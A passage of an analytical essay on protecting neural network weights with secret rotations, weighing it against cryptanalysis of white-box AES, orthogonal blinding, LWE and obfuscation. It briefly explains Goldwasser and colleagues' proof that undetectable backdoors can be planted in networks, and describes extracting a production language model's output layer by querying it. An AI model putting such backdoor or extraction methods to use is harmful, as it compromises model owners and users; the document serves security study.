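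A year later Kun Liu, Chris Giannella and Hillol Kargupta published two attacks on transformations that preserve distance. One relies on known pairs, as with the Hill cipher. The other, the known-sample attack, needs only a separate sample from the same population. The attacker computes the sample's covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the columns vary and how they vary together. The covariance matrix of the rotated data is approximately RΣRᵀ. If the original records vary most in direction v, the rotated records vary most in direction Rv, by the same amount. The attacker can therefore rank the main directions of each dataset by variance and match them.

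This determines R except for the sign of each direction, which leaves 2ᵈ candidates for records with d columns. The attacker undoes each candidate and picks the one whose result looks most like the sample. The attack cannot separate directions with equal variance, and it cannot settle a sign if the data look the same when flipped. If the data look the same from every direction, the attack reveals nothing about the rotation, and the Haar argument from the previous section is right. Real records seldom look like that, and here the attacker used their shape to recover the rotation without a single known pair.

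### White-box AES

The schemes in this group that most resemble protected models come from white-box cryptography, which tries to hide a key inside software that the attacker owns and can inspect while it runs. *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (Chow, Eisen and colleagues, 2002) attempts this for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used modern cipher. The intended uses included products such as pay-TV boxes, whose owners might want to extract a key and publish it.

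AES with a 128-bit key works in ten rounds. In each round it combines the data with part of the key, replaces every byte according to a fixed public table called the S-box, and mixes the bytes by a public linear step. Chow and colleagues turned the whole computation into lookup tables and surrounded each table with random encodings that its neighbours undo. If X and Y are two successive steps and F, G and H are secret reversible encodings, the software contains only the combined tables, and

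(H ∘ Y ∘ G⁻¹) ∘ (G ∘ X ∘ F⁻¹) = H ∘ (Y ∘ X) ∘ F⁻¹.

The secret G cancels, just as the rotation cancels between two layers of a network. Some encodings were linear, and others scrambled four bits at a time nonlinearly. The surrounding program also had to encode the input and decode the output, so that a thief could not use the stolen tables directly as a copy of the cipher. With this protection, the tables take up 770,048 bytes, compared with 4,352 for a conventional implementation, and each encryption needs 3,104 lookups instead of about 300 operations.

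The security argument was close to the one that Long and colleagues now make for rotated weights. Many combinations of key and encoding could have produced the same table, so a single table did not identify the key. Chow and colleagues called the number of such combinations the table's "ambiguity", and estimated it at about 2⁴⁸ for the weakest type of table and 2⁵⁴⁶ for the strongest. They wrote that such counts are useful only if no efficient attack bypasses most of the search, and they expected no perfect long-term defence to exist.

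Two years later, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, extracted the whole key in fewer than 2³⁰ steps, which a PC can do in minutes. They agreed that individual tables showed nothing obvious about the key, but they studied all the tables of one round together, treating them as a box with four input bytes and four output bytes. An attacker who has the software can feed this box any input.

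The attack first removes the nonlinear part of the encodings. If the attacker holds three of the input bytes fixed, an output byte depends on the fourth input x as

y = Q(α·f(x) ⊕ β),

where Q is the secret output encoding, f contains the key and the input encoding, α is a public constant, ⊕ is bitwise addition and β depends on the fixed bytes. Changing one of the fixed bytes changes only β. The attacker runs one version backwards and the other forwards, so that f cancels. What remains is a function that undoes Q, adds a constant and applies Q again. By collecting this function for all 256 possible constants, the attacker can reconstruct Q up to a linear map and a shift.

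Next the attack removes most of the linear part, which is the step most like recovering a secret basis. Each of the four output bytes is a mixture of the same four inputs, with public coefficients 1, 2 and 3. Comparing how two output bytes respond to the same input changes gives a matrix of the form AΛA⁻¹, where A is the secret linear map and Λ is multiplication by a constant. The public design allows only 16 values for this constant. The attacker then finds A, up to one unknown factor, by solving 64 linear equations in 64 unknowns.

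The attacker uses the S-box to find the remaining unknowns, a factor and a shift. For each of the 65,536 possible combinations, the attacker undoes the S-box and checks whether the result is a linear map plus a constant, which happens only for the right combination. The attacker then computes the key from the recovered encodings of neighbouring rounds.

The attack recovered the secret because the encodings left much of the public structure of AES intact and the attacker could choose the inputs. This is a warning for neural networks, where an argument about one disguised matrix may have little bearing on several matrices that share a secret.

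Billet and colleagues were cautious about generalising from their attack, because parts of it depend on features of AES and they saw no proof that strong white-box versions of other ciphers were impossible. But *Cryptanalysis of White-Box Implementations* (Michiels, Gorissen and Hollmann, 2008) later showed that the techniques of Chow and colleagues are insecure for a whole class of ciphers. *Revisiting the BGE Attack on a White-Box AES Implementation* (De Mulder, Roelse and Preneel, 2013) improved the 2004 attack so that it takes only about 2²² steps. *White-Box Cryptography* (Bos, Hubain and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 2017 attackers had publicly broken every published white-box approach for standard ciphers.

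### The WhibOx contests

Most of these breaks required detailed knowledge of the design, which commercial products do not disclose. The WhibOx contests, held since 2017, show what happens when designers keep their methods secret. A designer submits source code for a cipher with a hidden key, the server publishes the code, and attackers try to extract the key. Neither side has to explain its methods. The contests also provide a count of everything that people tried, which a collection of broken schemes lacks.

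| Contest | Algorithm | Entries | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 13 lasted more than a day, and none more than 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 3 were still standing at the close, but fell days or weeks later |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | None lasted more than 35 hours |

The figures for 2017 and 2019 come mainly from *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020), and those for 2021 from *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022). The organisers of WhibOx (2019) give the 28-day limit for the first contest. Barbu and colleagues say that some entries survived all attacks in 2019, but this holds only for the contest period. The results slides for WhibOx (2019) show that many designers submitted just before the deadline, which left attackers only about three weeks.

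The three contests attracted 218 entries in total, and attackers eventually broke all of them. Anyone could enter, and many entries shared weaknesses that one automated method could exploit, so the breaks don't amount to 218 independent tests. Differential computation analysis broke most of the 2017 entries. In this attack, the attacker records the values that a program computes over many runs, guesses part of the key, and looks for recorded values that correlate with the values implied by the guess. The attacker doesn't need to understand the design, because the encodings often fail to remove the correlation.

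The 2021 contest is weaker evidence about secret transformations than its short survival times suggest, because most entries could be broken without undoing an encoding. ECDSA, a digital signature algorithm, needs a fresh secret number for each signature. If two signatures share this number, anyone can compute the key from them. An attacker could switch off any outside source of randomness, so many designers derived the number from the message, but did so badly. Barbu's team broke 60% of the entries by finding repeated numbers and could break 72% by exploiting biased ones.

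A more relevant case is the winner of the 2017 contest, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg. Goubin, Rivain and two colleagues broke it with a good deal of reverse engineering and an attack on linear masking. This common defence splits a sensitive bit x into several shares that add up to x, and scatters them among the many values that the program computes. An attacker who records w values per run, v₁ to v_w, does not know which of them are shares. But some fixed choice of coefficients a₁ to a_w, each 0 or 1, must satisfy

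a₁v₁ ⊕ a₂v₂ ⊕ … ⊕ a_w v_w = x

on every run. The attacker guesses part of the key, predicts x for slightly more than w runs, and tries to solve the equations. If the guess is wrong, there is almost certainly no solution. The number of shares makes no difference to the cost, so splitting the secret more finely does not help. Here the designer reused a linear secret, and the correct guess supplied the known pairs.

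The Luxembourg team's three winning entries in 2019 combined linear and nonlinear masking and shuffled the order of operations. They lasted longer, and Goubin and colleagues needed a new attack to break them all, one that traces how values depend on one another. Barbu and colleagues thought the 2019 results showed "a certain maturity" in white-box AES.

WhibOx (2024) set designers the ECDSA task again. The organisers list scores but not survival times. In these contests, an attacker who breaks an entry receives the points that entry has accumulated. The designers' two highest scores, 224.03 and 160.15, are also the attackers' two highest, which implies that attackers broke both leading entries.

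The contest entries had secret designs as well as secret encodings. Goubin's group notes that a secret design can make a white-box product hard to break in practice, because known attacks on its structure do not apply directly. Attackers still broke the entries despite this advantage, which a published secret-basis scheme gives up.

### Hiding a radio signal in noise

Orthogonal blinding applies a secret linear transformation to radio signals instead of software. A transmitter with several antennas adds artificial noise to the data it sends, shaped so that the noise from the different antennas cancels at the intended receiver. Anyone elsewhere receives a mixture of data and noise. The transmitter shapes the noise using the radio channel between itself and the intended receiver, a matrix that serves as the key.

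Schulz and colleagues showed how an eavesdropper can learn to remove the noise. The eavesdropper needs at least as many antennas as the transmitter, because fewer would not provide enough equations to separate the data from the noise. The eavesdropper multiplies the received signals by an adjustable matrix, compares the result with data already known from message headers, and changes the matrix slightly to reduce the error. After some repetitions, the matrix also removes the noise from the rest of the message, because the channel has stayed the same.

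In their example, the eavesdropper guesses 70 bytes of headers, about 3% of a full-length Wi-Fi frame. In their simulations, this was enough to reduce the eavesdropper's error rate below 10%, compared with 75% for random guessing. On real radios, the eavesdropper took longer to learn the matrix and made errors more often. When the eavesdropper and the receiver were close together, the receiver still got more of the data right.

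The eavesdropper does not even need to know any part of the message exactly. In *Profiling the Strength of Physical-Layer Security* (2016), Zheng, Schulz and colleagues recorded about 100,000 Wi-Fi frames and found that many header fields take only a few common values. Their simulated eavesdropper guesses a likely value, adjusts the matrix to fit, and keeps the change if another part of the decoded message becomes more regular. The matrix usually settled within a few rounds. The abstract gives a final error rate below 1%, but the detailed results show roughly 10%, close to what the best possible matrix would achieve under the same conditions.

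Their explanation of why this works applies well beyond radio. Let K be the key, M the message and C what the eavesdropper receives, and let H measure uncertainty in bits. If M and C together determine K, and K and C together determine M, then

H(K | C) = H(M | C) ≤ H(M).

Once the eavesdropper has C, the remaining uncertainty about the key cannot exceed the original uncertainty about the message. The same relation holds for a rotation of a weight matrix with independent rows, since the original and rotated matrices together determine the rotation. This limits how long the key can remain unknown in principle, but does not measure the work needed to find it. Zheng and colleagues state that their search problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, but simple trial and error solved the cases they simulated.

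They also found that blinding remains relatively secure for sending a short burst of random bits, fewer than the number of antennas on the transmitter. An eavesdropper can't predict random bits, and a short burst ends before the key has been in use for long.

### How far the record carries over

Defenders of secret bases can reply that broken schemes are overrepresented in the published record, because a researcher who breaks a scheme has something to publish, while one who tries for six months and gives up usually does not. Hubain and Teuwen (2016), in *Design de cryptographie white box*, observe that sellers of white-box software generally ignore Kerckhoffs's principle, keep the details secret and change the design if somebody breaks it. Some of their products may have held up for years, and others may have failed without the public hearing of it.

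The WhibOx results answer part of this objection because they cover every entry, but they are not evidence about the products of companies that chose not to enter. The contest rules also limited how large and slow an entry could be. A scheme for protecting weights faces similar limits, though, since a company adopts it only if the model still runs at a reasonable speed.

A better reply is that many keyed systems with public designs have lasted, such as AES. The US government chose AES in 2000 from 15 candidates after a public competition, and its security since then has rested on the key alone. The best known general attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key, published in 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key. But AES is a selected example, since it is famous because it survived. Cryptanalysts found weaknesses in several of the other candidates and broke one, MAGENTA,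 at the conference where its designers presented it. A public design with a secret key can therefore be very strong, but people trust AES because so many attempts to break it failed, and schemes to protect weights have not yet had that scrutiny.

AES also owes its strength to the S-box, which puts a nonlinear step between successive uses of the key. Without it, the whole cipher would be a public linear map plus a key-dependent constant, and a single known block would reveal the constant and let anyone decrypt the rest. A secret basis lacks this protection. Neural networks have nonlinear steps too, but these only restrict which function-preserving transforms the designer can choose, and do not mix the secrets together as the S-box does.

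The sceptics have more trouble explaining the survival of the McEliece cryptosystem, which Robert McEliece proposed in 1978. Its owner takes the structured matrix of an error-correcting code and disguises it by multiplying it by a secret invertible matrix and a secret permutation. The owner publishes the result, and anyone can encrypt with it. Researchers have tried for more than four decades to remove the disguise. They have forced users to choose larger matrices, but mainly by improving general decoding methods that ignore the disguise. So a secret linear transformation inside a public algorithm can withstand decades of attack. However, McEliece also draws the code from an enormous family, the Goppa codes. When other designers substituted codes with more structure, such as Reed–Solomon codes, attackers recovered the structure and broke the schemes.

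A network's weights fall somewhere between these cases. In white-box AES, the attacker knew everything behind the encodings except a 128-bit key. A secret basis may hide billions of unknown numbers, so an attacker who has never seen any version of the model knows much less than Billet and colleagues did. A public checkpoint makes the problem more like white-box AES, because it lets the attacker predict most of the hidden weights. The record therefore gives good reason to distrust a fixed linear secret used repeatedly on predictable material, but much less reason to expect recovery if the material is unpredictable and the attacker sees little of it.

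Someone attacking a model can also use approximate weights, much as the radio eavesdropper could use an imperfect matrix, whereas someone attacking white-box AES needs the exact key. Attackers' failure to recover a model's exact basis is therefore weaker evidence of safety than their failure to recover a white-box AES key.

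## The case that only a hardness proof or standard cryptography will do

Defenders of a secret basis point to its size and randomness, while sceptics point to how similar secrets have fared. Neither argument settles the matter, because attackers find some hidden linear structures almost at once but have made little progress against others, such as the disguised codes of the McEliece cryptosystem. A cryptographer might therefore ask for a proof that anyone who recovers the basis could also solve a well-studied problem that nobody knows how to solve. Without such a proof, on this view, the owner should protect the weights with standard cryptography and rely on the basis only to delay attackers.

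AES, a standard cipher, has no hardness proof, but its long record of failed attacks can stand in for one. A new scheme has no such record, so the quickest way to establish comparable trust in it is to prove that breaking it is at least as hard as solving an older problem that has long resisted attack.

### Which way a reduction must run

Cryptographers call a proof of this kind a hardness reduction. Let H be the old problem and P the attacker's task, such as recovering a basis. The proof gives a procedure that turns any instance of H into an instance of P, and turns the answer to P back into an answer to H. An efficient attack on the scheme would therefore solve H. The reduction does not show how hard H itself is, as Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*.

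It is easy to get the direction of a reduction wrong. Rewriting P as an instance of H proves only that a solver for H would also solve P, so P is no harder than H and may be far easier. For example, 3x = 6 is a noisy linear equation with zero noise. A method for solving noisy linear equations would solve it, but it is easy to solve without one. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, find this mistake, among others, in the security argument for ArrowCloak, a weight-protection scheme.

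The proof must also produce instances of P that look like the ones the scheme creates when it draws its secrets at random. If the proof covered only specially constructed weight matrices, a typical model might still be easy to attack.

A hard underlying problem does not guarantee a secure scheme either. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), Olejnik and Naskrecki had AI agents search published cryptographic designs for flaws, then checked the findings themselves. Eight designs failed at their designers' stated parameters or claims, and every failure was in the construction, not the underlying assumption. One was a commitment scheme, which is supposed to bind its user to a single message, but the user could open the commitment to any message. In another, an earlier attack had recovered a secret permutation, from which the old decryption key could be computed with linear algebra.

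### Learning with Errors

Designers of linear schemes would most like to borrow from Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Its secret is a list s of n whole numbers, and the attacker receives linear equations about s that are all slightly wrong.

To produce them, the owner fixes a number q, the modulus, and keeps only the remainder after division by q in every calculation. For each equation, the owner draws a list a of n numbers uniformly at random from 0 to q − 1. The owner also draws a small error e, independently of everything else and usually from a normal distribution rounded to whole numbers, and releases a together with

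b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q).

Every equation uses a new a and a new e but the same s. The lists a, stacked as rows, form a uniformly random matrix A, and the attacker has to find s from A and b = As + e (mod q).

Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives an example with q = 17 and s = (0, 13, 9, 11). One of the released equations is

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 (mod 17).

The exact value of the left side is 262, which leaves 7 after division by 17, so the error here is 1.

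Without the errors, the attacker could find s from about n equations by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. Elimination adds and subtracts multiples of the equations, which also combines their errors. The errors soon spread over the whole range from 0 to 16, leaving equations with almost no information about s.

The matrix has to be uniform so that it offers no shortcuts. For example, an attacker who saw many equations with a = (1, 0, 0, 0) could find s₁ despite the errors by taking the most common answer. With a uniform matrix, only one equation in 17⁴ = 83,521 has this form, and for realistic n and q such equations are far too rare to collect. The errors have to be independent because, if they followed a common pattern, the attacker might be able to estimate it and subtract it.

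Schemes for neural networks usually lack a modulus. Without one, a guess close to s predicts values close to b, so an attacker can start with a poor guess and improve it, or find the best fit directly with least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a line through noisy data. With a modulus, if a guess is off by 1 in a single place, each predicted b is off by the matching entry of a, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to q − 1, so an almost correct guess fits no better than a random one.

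*LWE Without Modular Reduction and Improved Side-Channel Attacks Against BLISS* (Bootle, Delaplace and colleagues, 2018) proves that LWE without a modulus can be solved efficiently under mild conditions, provided the errors are not enormously larger than the entries of a. Earlier researchers had noticed that the signature scheme BLISS leaked noisy linear equations about its key, but they thought nobody could exploit them because solving them looked like LWE. The equations had no modulus, however, and Bootle's group used them to recover every key. The earlier researchers' own attack used a different leak and worked on about 7% of keys.

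A secret rotation acts on ordinary real numbers, so it lacks this protection. Fine-tuning does add something like noise, since an attacker with the public checkpoint knows the original weights only approximately. But this noise is also real-valued, and it is unlikely to be independent of the weights because training produced it. A resemblance to LWE is therefore no reason to think the rotation is hard to find.

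There are better reasons to think LWE itself is hard. All the algorithms in Regev's survey take a number of steps exponential in n. More importantly, Regev proved that anyone who could solve random LWE instances could also solve certain problems for every lattice, including the hardest. A lattice is the set of points one can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors, and one of these problems is to estimate the length of its shortest nonzero vector. For moduli of the size cryptographers prefer, the proof either turns the LWE solver into a quantum algorithm for the lattice problems or relies on a slightly less standard assumption about lattices.

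### Rotations that are easy or hard to find

An attacker who knows an invertible matrix B, such as a lattice basis, and its rotated version OB can recover the secret orthogonal matrix by computing O = (OB)B⁻¹, as with the Hill cipher. A computer can do this in seconds even for matrices as wide as a language model's hidden state. In the small network from the first section, the original layer was A = ((1, 2), (3, 1)) and the released one was A' = ((−1.8, 0.4), (2.6, 2.2)). Multiplying A' by A⁻¹ gives the secret rotation, ((0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6)).

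In the lattice isomorphism problem, the attacker again knows B, but the owner releases B' = OBU. The extra matrix U is secret. Both U and its inverse have whole-number entries, so BU is another basis of the same lattice. With U = ((2, 1), (1, 1)), the released layer in the example becomes ((−3.2, −1.4), (7.4, 4.8)). Its columns have lengths √65 and 5, whereas those of A have lengths √10 and √5. Multiplying the released layer by A⁻¹ now gives ((−0.2, −1), (1.4, 2)), which is not a rotation.

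In two dimensions an attacker can find U easily. Cryptographers believe that this is infeasible in hundreds of dimensions for well-chosen lattices. The running time of the best proven algorithm for lattices in general, by Ishay Haviv and Regev, grows roughly like nⁿ, where n is the dimension. In 2022 Léo Ducas and Wessel van Woerden proposed encryption and signature schemes based on the problem.

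The rotation contributes nothing to this difficulty. The attacker can compute

B'ᵀB' = Uᵀ(BᵀB)U,

from which O has vanished because OᵀO = I. Once the attacker has found U, the rotation follows from O = B'U⁻¹B⁻¹. All the difficulty is in the whole-number scrambling.

The owner of a network usually cannot use such a U, because some later step would have to undo it. Inside a feed-forward block, the activation function allows little more than reordering the coordinates. A reordering is a valid U but a very weak one, because it leaves the length of every column unchanged. Unless several columns have the same length, an attacker who knows B can match the columns by length and then compute O as before.

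### What a program can hide

A model file is a program, so the general theory of hiding secrets in programs also applies. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues defined virtual black-box obfuscation, an ideal in which anything an attacker can efficiently learn from the disguised program, they could also learn by running it without seeing the code. This is a strict form of the black-box baseline, and they proved that no method can achieve it for every program.

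The argument uses two programs that share two long random secrets, α and β. Program C returns β when its input is α and returns zero otherwise. Program D takes another program as input and returns 1 if that program turns α into β, and zero otherwise. Anyone who holds working code for C, however well disguised, can feed it to D and get 1. Someone who can only send queries to C and D will almost certainly see only zeros, so the code reveals something that the queries do not. C and D can also be combined into a single program.

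This rules out a universal method, not every particular one. Canetti, Rothblum and Varia, in *Obfuscation of Hyperplane Membership*, describe many of the impossible examples as contrived, and they succeed in hiding a linear secret. Their program tests whether an input x is at right angles to a secret vector a. The owner picks a random element g of a group in which exponents are hard to find, and releases g^a₁, g^a₂ and so on. Anyone can then compute

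(g^a₁)^x₁ × (g^a₂)^x₂ × … = g^(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …),

which is the group's identity element exactly when x passes the test. The user learns whether x is at right angles to a, but not how far off it is. The proof needs a new and strong assumption about the group, and works only when the number of coordinates is a fixed constant.

A linear layer outputs the value a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … itself. Anyone who can query the layer with chosen inputs can recover each weight aᵢ by setting xᵢ to 1 and the other coordinates to 0, so even ideal obfuscation would not protect a single linear layer. It could do more for a whole network, whose weights are much harder to deduce from its outputs.

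Barak's group also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that nobody be able to tell apart the disguised versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. Two copies of a network in different bases meet both conditions if one ignores rounding. This obfuscation would therefore hide which basis the owner trained in, but anyone who copied the disguised model could still run it.

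Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first general obfuscation method in 2013. It and many of its successors relied on algebraic tools called multilinear maps, whose security nobody had tested for long, and within a few years attackers had broken many of the proposals. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction and proved it secure under four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. One of these was LWE, which a later version does not need. This history supports the third view, because researchers came to trust obfuscation when somebody connected it to older problems rather than making the methods more complicated.

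### A secret in the weights of a simple network

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a secret structure in the weights of certain simple networks. Nobody without the secret can efficiently tell such a network from an honestly trained one, even with all its weights and training data. For one family of networks, the proof shows that any efficient test for the hidden structure would also solve a variant of LWE with continuous values. So a secret can stay hidden in weights that are open to full inspection, at least in some networks and if that LWE variant is hard to solve.

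The proof does not extend to a rotated transformer. It covers networks with a layer of random weights that training never changes, so the exact distribution of an honest layer is known, and the proof only has to show that a doctored layer looks like a draw from it. A language model's weights are trained, and nobody can write down their distribution. An attacker may also have a public checkpoint close to them. The aims differ too, since Goldwasser and colleagues' trainer hides the existence of a secret in weights that anyone may copy and use, while the owner of a rotated model wants to stop people from using the weights.

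### What the guarantees cost

None of the proofs in this section covers recovering a basis from a rotated transformer, and the methods that come with proofs take a lot of computation. Indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for programs of any practical size. Homomorphic encryption is more realistic. A company could encrypt a model's weights and let a customer's device compute with them, but the answers would also be encrypted, so the device would have to send each one to whoever holds the key, either the company or a TEE.

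Computing on encrypted data is also slow. In 2024 Jungho Moon and colleagues' system THOR took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run a 128-token text through BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights. Without encryption, this takes a fraction of a second. THOR encrypts only the user's text, and running the model with encrypted weights as well would take longer.

The owner can also encrypt the weights with AES and decrypt them only inside a TEE. AES is well tested, but the TEE then has to run the whole model, which is slow. Disguised weights are meant to avoid this slowdown. Keeping the model on the owner's servers also avoids it, but then the model can't run on the customer's device.

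### How the assumptions fared in 2026

A guarantee based on an assumption can also lose value, and several results in 2026 bear on the assumptions above. The most prominent concerns structured LWE, a version of LWE that saves space by generating each block of rows in the matrix A from one random row, shifting its entries and changing some signs. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks had made essentially no use of this structure and had approached such problems as if they were as hard as unstructured ones.

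On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal version of its Claude model, that exploits it. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, which grows far more slowly than any exponential. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US government's standards for encryption and signatures that should resist quantum computers, both use structured LWE. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Earlier attacks would take far fewer operations, and even those are too many to carry out.

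The standards keep n at 256 and add blocks for more security, whereas the attack gains its advantage as n grows. Homomorphic encryption usually uses one block and an n in the tens of thousands, so the result seems more relevant there than to the standards, though the panel gives no estimate for that case. The result may also be relevant to Hawk, a proposed signature scheme based on lattice isomorphism, because Hawk uses lattices with the same kind of structure.

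Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use LWE with a fully random matrix, and no better conventional attack on either kind. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that three accompanying papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) improves the conventional attack on unstructured LWE, but only slightly and for two restricted ranges of parameters. One combines very small errors with a modulus of ordinary size, and the other combines ordinary errors with a very large modulus. The algorithm takes 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps. For n = 1,024, ln ln n is only about 1.9, so the saving at realistic sizes is small or may not exist, depending on the constants the formula omits.

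In August, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services made an even stronger claim, according to The Quantum Insider's *Amazon Researcher Claims Quantum Algorithm Could Challenge PQC Foundations*. He described a fast quantum algorithm for a problem that earlier work had connected to several hard lattice problems. If it worked, it could threaten unstructured lattices too, but in its statement three months later the panel still judged that the evidence favoured them. There is reason for caution, because in April 2024 a researcher announced a fast quantum algorithm for LWE and then withdrew the claim after two readers found a bug, as Schneier on Security's *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) records.

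The group assumptions behind the hyperplane program have lost more support this year. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time. Researchers in Bochum used this work to speed up the search for secret exponents in elliptic-curve groups, which are among the most widely used in cryptography. For curves over a b-bit prime field, the new method takes 2^O(b/(log b)^¼) steps, while general methods previously took exponential time. According to kjfriedo in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, the paper gives no running time for real key sizes.

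In early December the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once, citing recent discoveries that it did not describe. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already required larger curves.

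Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction also uses elliptic curves, but its proof needs its assumptions to hold only against attacks that take 2^(n^ε) steps, for some small positive ε. The proof therefore tolerates the Bochum algorithm, which is slower than that for large keys. A large quantum computer would still break the assumption about curves.

Respected assumptions evidently weaken too, and defenders of a secret basis could argue that this makes a proof worth less than cryptographers like to think. But Anthropic gave its results to several of the panel's members on 16 November, and the panel was able to estimate what they meant for ML-KEM within two weeks because everyone knew which problem ML-KEM depends on. Nobody has yet identified such a problem for a rotated transformer. How hard the basis is to find depends on what the rotated weights still reveal and what the attacker can compare them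 with, and researchers have to study the weights themselves to establish both.

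## What a change of basis leaves visible

A random rotation changes practically every number in a weight matrix, but many quantities computed from them stay exactly the same. The Haar argument is consistent with this because it applies only to choosing between candidates with the same lengths and angles. Anyone assessing a secret basis therefore needs to know whether these unchanged quantities are enough to identify the model.

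### Lengths, angles and attention scores

Suppose the owner rotates every hidden vector x to Rx. The inner product of two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, does not change:

(Rx)ᵀ(Ry) = xᵀRᵀRy = xᵀy.

Lengths and angles depend only on inner products, which is why they stay the same too.

Attention scores are also unchanged, for a related reason. An attention head computes a token's query as W_q x. The owner stores W_qRᵀ in place of W_q, so the rotated model computes W_qRᵀRx = W_q x, the same query. The keys also stay the same, and therefore so do the scores. If the owner also applies a second secret change of basis inside the head, the queries and keys change but their dot products do not.

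The example below applies the rotation from the small network in the first section to two tokens. The attention head has width one, so each query or key is a single number.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| Second token | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Query weights | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Key weights | (1, 3) | (−1.8, 2.6) |
| Lengths of the tokens | 5 and 2.24 | 5 and 2.24 |
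| Inner product of the tokens | 11 | 11 |
| First token's query × second token's key | 10 × 7 = 70 | 10 × 7 = 70 |
| Singular values of the token table | 5.46 and 0.37 | 5.46 and 0.37 |
| Average coordinate of the first token | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The token table is the matrix E whose rows are the two token vectors. Its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of EEᵀ, whose entries are all inner products, so the rotation also leaves them unchanged. The rotation does change the average coordinate, because that depends on the choice of axes.

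In a real model, a secret orthogonal change of basis leaves a great deal visible. The inner products between all the token embeddings determine the embedding table except for a rotation or reflection. Llama 3.2 1B has 128,256 tokens and a width of 2,048, so its table contains about 263 million numbers. A secret rotation has 2.1 million free parameters, so it hides less than 1% of the table's degrees of freedom.

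### What the outputs reveal about the last layer

An attacker can also learn something about the weights from the model's outputs, which the change of basis doesn't alter. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of commercial models that they could only query.

The last layer multiplies the final hidden vector by an output matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The open model LLaMA 7B, for instance, has 32,000 tokens but a hidden vector of only 4,096 numbers. Its score vectors therefore all lie in a 4,096-dimensional space, however many prompts one tries. The group collected score vectors for more prompts than the model's width and arranged them in a large matrix. The number of sizeable singular values gave the width, and the accompanying singular vectors gave a matrix

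W̃ = WG,

where G is an unknown square matrix as wide as the hidden state.

Commercial services returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens rather than raw scores, but they also let users add a bias to chosen tokens, which was enough to work out the rest. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the output matrices of its ada and babbage models for about $4 and $12 respectively. After they filled in the best-fitting G, the typical error was at most 7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with about 2 × 10⁻² for a randomly initialised matrix. They estimated that extracting the matrix of a version of GPT-3.5 would cost around $2,000, but confirmed only the model's width.

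No number of queries can fully determine the matrix G. The proof uses the same identity as the secret-basis schemes. Two models that differ only by a rotation of the hidden state return identical answers, so nobody can tell from the answers which one is running. This partly supports the defenders' view, because someone who has only a model's answers can never find its basis. But OpenAI had not disguised these models, and G was already the only part of the layer that stayed hidden, so a secret rotation would have hidden nothing more.

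In principle an attacker can narrow G down from any invertible matrix to an orthogonal one, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain that normalisation places the final hidden vector on a sphere, which the output matrix stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. The shape of the ellipse gives the singular values of W and the directions of its axes. They recovered the ellipse for a model with one million weights and a width of 64. They estimated that the queries alone would cost over $150,000 for a model of GPT-3.5's size, and that for one with 70 billion weights the queries would cost over $16 million and fitting the ellipse would take thousands of years. They note that this difficulty grows only polynomially with the width, "far from a cryptographic security guarantee".

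After Carlini's group warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. But according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI still offered a token bias and the log-probability of the top token in June 2025, which together let a user work out the log-probability of other tokens. By October, OpenAI was the only major provider Finlayson and colleagues knew of that gave access to log-probabilities, and it did so for only a few models.

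Withholding the probabilities is not a complete defence either. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the whole 512 × 64 output matrix of a small model from its generated tokens alone, again up to an invertible matrix. Carlini's group, though, saw no obvious way to go beyond the last layer and no immediate practical use for it.

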